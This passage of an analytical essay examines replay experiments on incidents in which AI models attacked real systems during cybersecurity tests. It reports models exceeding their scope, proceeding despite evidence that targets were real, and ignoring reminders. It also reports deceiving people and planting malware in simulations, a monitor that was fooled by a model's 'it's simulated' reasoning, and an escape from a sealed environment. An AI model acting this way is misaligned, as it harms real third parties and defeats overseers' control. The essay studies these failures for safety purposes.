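Anthropic does not report a replay certificate for the simulated tools. It could not reasonably have compared them with a live continuation, because that would have meant putting the model back on the internet to attack a real target. But the transcripts contain thousands of real tool outputs, so the researchers could have run the same calls through the simulator and measured how often the model's next action changed.

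### Whether a false belief explains what Mythos 5 did

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. If it attacked because it believed this, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

The researchers tested this at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67. At action 67, adding signs of a real server raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. With or without those signs, the model acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays. At action 58, it did so in between 74 and 89 percent of replays, with no significant difference between the versions. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real site or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

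The model did change its behavior after a more explicit edit, which added a line to a tool output stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never continued with its original approach, but in 22 percent of these replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

These results suggest that Mythos 5 was willing to go ahead when it was unsure whether it would harm someone, but not when it was certain it would. That makes the false belief a poor excuse. Similarly, if a person fires a gun into a building that may be empty, we don't usually judge them only by whether they thought it was empty.

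If software can deserve blame, how much the model would deserve depends on how likely it should have thought real harm was. At one point, Mythos 5 was asked for the probability that its target was real and said 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 percent. Chockler and Halpern's measure weights possible outcomes by the agent's beliefs, so those numbers would imply very little blame. The measure gives a more sensible answer if we instead use the probability that the evidence supported.

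To find out what the evidence supported, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, by itself, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real after about 1 percent of its actions.

This comparison probably overstates the model's bias, because it changes more than one thing. The copies saw no earlier context, so they apparently had not read the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to suspect a simulation. They also had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model could ignore the issue, as it did after 27 percent of its actions. A better test would keep the original instructions, remove only the model's own earlier reasoning and actions, and ask both versions the same question.

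Where the researchers cut the transcript also limits the conclusion. Mythos 5 published the package at around action 1,400. When the researchers interrupted the transcript shortly after action 67, the model often acknowledged that it might affect real systems, but it almost never did by the time it published the package. The replays from actions 58 and 67 are therefore about its decision to pursue the plan, and it might have responded differently to the same evidence 1,300 actions later.

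The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap between what a model said and what it did in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a software project during one of the institute's own tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, edited the summary that the model used to remember its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

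These results make it less likely that the pattern came from one unusual transcript. However, they are only a partly independent check on the method, because both teams used a language model to simulate the tools and discussed their findings as they worked.

### When the record shows the model ignoring a reminder

Anthropic also inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. The reminder's effectiveness depended on how many of the model's own turns came after it.

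| Turns between the reminder and the replayed action | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 percent |
| 1 | 55 percent |
| 2 | 45 percent |
| 3 | 40 percent |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it is already following it. That is plausible, but the 40 percent figure does not measure how often a reminder would have worked if sent three turns earlier.

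The intervening turns appear to come from the original run, which had no reminder. Keeping them creates a history in which the model reads the reminder and continues anyway. If the reminder worked as well at the earlier point, and the researchers re-ran everything after it, about 90 percent of the runs would have stopped immediately, before the next three turns. The 40 percent figure applies only to the unusual runs in which the model has already continued past the reminder. It is useful for understanding long tasks, where such lapses may occur, but it understates the value of a timely reminder.

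Järviniemi and colleagues' edits have the same problem. Their edited summary implies that the model learned earlier that the maintainer was real, but still describes it as about to attack. If the model had known that, it might never have prepared the attack.

Every one of these replays begins with a record of earlier misconduct, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may misbehave partly because it is continuing what the transcript already contains. This is a problem for estimating how prone Mythos 5 is to such conduct, which requires runs that start from the beginning. But an investigator who wants to know what would have stopped this run at action 67 should keep the first 66 actions, because the model really had taken them.

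### The research model that stopped

The research model stopped in the recorded run after recognising a real company. When Anthropic returned to the moment of recognition and let the model continue for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays. The original decision to stop had looked like the one encouraging event in the first three incidents, but most runs from the same point would have ended much worse.

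In the other 94.5 percent of continuations, the model might still have stopped later. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, so that after carrying on once it would nearly always carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic says it does not know which is closer to the truth. Longer continuations could help settle this.

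The researchers then changed what the model saw or thought at this point.

| Change | Replays that stood down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 percent |
| A fictional company name, or other identifying details that look fake | 0 percent |
| Reasoning that begins with a neutral statement | 14 percent |
| Reasoning that begins by stating that the environment is simulated | 0 percent |
| Reasoning that begins by stating that the environment is real | 100 percent |

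The neutral statement is a control for the other two. Unless the rise from 5.5 to 14 percent was due to chance, writing any opening for the model's reasoning made it somewhat more likely to stop. The effect of stating that the environment was real is therefore about 86 percentage points, measured against the neutral statement, not 94.5. The test of the reminder to Mythos 5 had no such control.

The 100 percent figure shows that the model would stop if it concluded that the environment was real, but the researchers supplied that conclusion. When they replayed the earlier stretch in which the model had tried to work out for itself whether the environment was real, it concluded 75 percent of the time that the internet was a simulation.

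Another edit changed the model's options rather than its beliefs. The new instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered that its target was gone. It gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of the replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. The option to end the task would therefore have been most useful early, before the model had looked for other targets.

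### Why evidence of reality did not stop Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 had already noticed that its target was real. When the researchers interrupted the attack to ask, it said so 89 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the time it also said it was authorised to access the system. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it could reach the company's site from the exercise network and the names matched.

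The model already believed the company was real, so the edits that tested the relevant belief were those about permission, not those that made the company look more real.

| Edit | Only viewed pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass its access controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 percent | 20.8 percent | 69 percent |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50 percent | 16.7 percent | 67 percent |
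| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8 percent | 2.1 percent | 23 percent |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

The formula from the previous section, 1 − p₀/p₁, gives a rough estimate of the notice's effect. Of the replays in which the model acted against the target, at least two thirds would have gone differently with the notice in place. For the more serious actions in the third column, the share is at least 90 percent. These figures come from short continuations of one of the four runs, started at chosen points, so they don't show that a notice would have protected the company throughout the attack.

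The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, zero actions after the operator's message would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent, and the difference between 69 and 67 percent would be a single replay.

When asked who had granted its authorisation and whether that covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. It could evidently reason about permission, but without prompting, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays.

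### Other models and fresh simulations

Anthropic also wanted to know whether newer models would have behaved better, so it had them continue the same transcripts for one turn. The approximate figures below show how often each model did not go ahead.

| Model continuing | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote it | 23 percent | Near 0 | 17 percent |
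| Opus 5 | 100 percent | Near 0 | 48 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85 percent | 75 percent | 82 percent |

Mythos 5.1 did better in all three cases, while Opus 5's result depended heavily on the transcript. Someone who replayed only the Mythos 5 incident might have concluded that Opus 5 was safe in such situations.

A new model in this test inherits actions it did not choose. It may continue an attack it would never have begun, which would make it look worse than it is, or it may stop because the earlier reasoning doesn't resemble its own, which would make it look better. One turn is too short to tell which effect is larger. Still, the recorded history did not force the next step, since some models stopped where the original usually went ahead.

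To remove the inherited history, Anthropic built new exercises in which a language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the whole environment from the start. The exercises could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious software, in 82 percent of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

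The new exercises have a different weakness: a model that says it is in a simulation is right. In every run with severe harm, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. These runs therefore don't show whether Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would attack real people or went ahead only because they had noticed that the people were invented. That explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5, because in the replays from action 67 it was just as likely to go ahead after saying that the target might be real.

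Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, since some models also say this in real use. That seems right for deciding which models need further testing. But the 31 and 33 percent figures are much less useful as estimates of how often a model would do harm outside a test, particularly because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

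A replay from the middle of a real transcript preserves genuine evidence that the internet was real, but it also preserves the misconduct. A fresh simulation removes both. Each method suggests that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than Mythos 5.1, and together they support that comparison more strongly than either would alone.

### How Anthropic revised its July account

Anthropic's view of the incidents changed considerably in six weeks. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July, a week after the company began its review. In it, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated.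 It acknowledged, however, that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally would have.

By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two problems in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The September assessment kept both claims about the models and supported them with replays. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said they believed.

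The July account implied that the models would have stopped if they had known the truth. This was partly right, since Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when a tool output left no doubt that the target was real. In the replays, however, much weaker evidence led it to say the target might be real but barely changed what it did. For Opus 4.7, the mistaken belief that mattered was about permission.

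In July, Anthropic noted that only its newest model had stopped, which fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better, though it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. The replays undermined that pattern, the most hopeful part of its account, and after the 5.5 percent result Anthropic said the stop was possibly luck.

### Two but-for causes, and several more

Anthropic now calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" of the incidents and says that it exposed a second failure in the models. Both failures were but-for causes, like the two careless drivers in the Supreme Court's example of a collision. The same conduct would have reached no outside system if the environment had been sealed, and the open connection would have done no damage had the models stopped at the edge of the exercise.

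The configuration error was more than a coincidence, even given the model's conduct. A hacking exercise is sealed to keep attacks away from real systems, so this harm came from the same risk that made the error serious.

Investigators can test other changes in the same way, but the evidence for them varies.

| Change | Evidence that it would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|
| Seal the environment | Follows from the network's design, whatever the model does, as long as the seal holds |
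| Use a model that respects the limits of the exercise | Mythos 5.1 usually stopped at the chosen points, but not always |
| State the scope in the prompt | Reminders often worked, but Mythos 5 frequently broke a stated scope in fresh simulations |
| Let the model give up | The research model always did so soon after losing its target |
| Monitor the run and block harmful actions | New monitors reliably caught the behaviour when run on the transcripts |

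The condition on the first row matters because sealing can fail. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. Sealing the environment also doesn't change how the model behaves. In the AISI tests, the organisers had deliberately enabled internet access, so there was no configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

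In July, Anthropic thought it likely that a clear statement of scope would have kept the models off the internet. The later simulations make this doubtful for Mythos 5, which did severe harm in 82 percent of runs even though the harmful solution was outside the stated scope. The wording may also matter. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a faulty environment does give the model access, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim is false and gives the model a reason to dismiss what it sees.

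Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers a failure of monitoring common to that summer's incidents at several organisations. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Investigators can test a monitor on the recorded transcript without running the model, but only up to the first action it would have denied. Anthropic reports that a monitor used in its coding product would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor would therefore have intervened, but the remaining 34 percent might not have gone ahead as recorded. In a few replays that started from a denial, the model often tried similar actions and was denied again.

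The type of monitor also matters. A monitor that reads transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

Anthropic also ran something close to a counterfactual replay of the model's training. It had dropped some early training tasks that reward a model for accepting a limit, partly because it saw signs that they made models lazy and staff found the version without them more usable. It later resumed training from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through, this time with a wider range of such tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one 4.1. Anthropic now thinks dropping the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed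 to the model's conduct. The experiment supports this for biased reasoning in simulated tests, but nobody has replayed the original incident with the retrained version.

### METR's investigation

All these replay results come from Anthropic, whose own models and tests were at fault. Outsiders can read the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has released, but they cannot repeat the replays without access to the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The research model is not public at all.

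Anthropic has therefore engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing giving METR access to every transcript and permission to sample from the models. The agreement Anthropic announced in September also lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic staff to share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

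METR had not published findings on the incidents by early November. It published two assessments of Anthropic that autumn, both on other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

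An incident report with similar redactions would give readers a second opinion but little means of checking it. The most useful things METR could publish are the number of replays behind each percentage, a comparison of the automated grades with human ones, and a test of the simulated tools against the recorded outputs. With access to the models, METR could also re-run the turns that follow an early scope reminder instead of reusing the recorded ones. That would show whether the 40 percent reflects the model's tendency to continue what it had started or the way the researchers built the replay.
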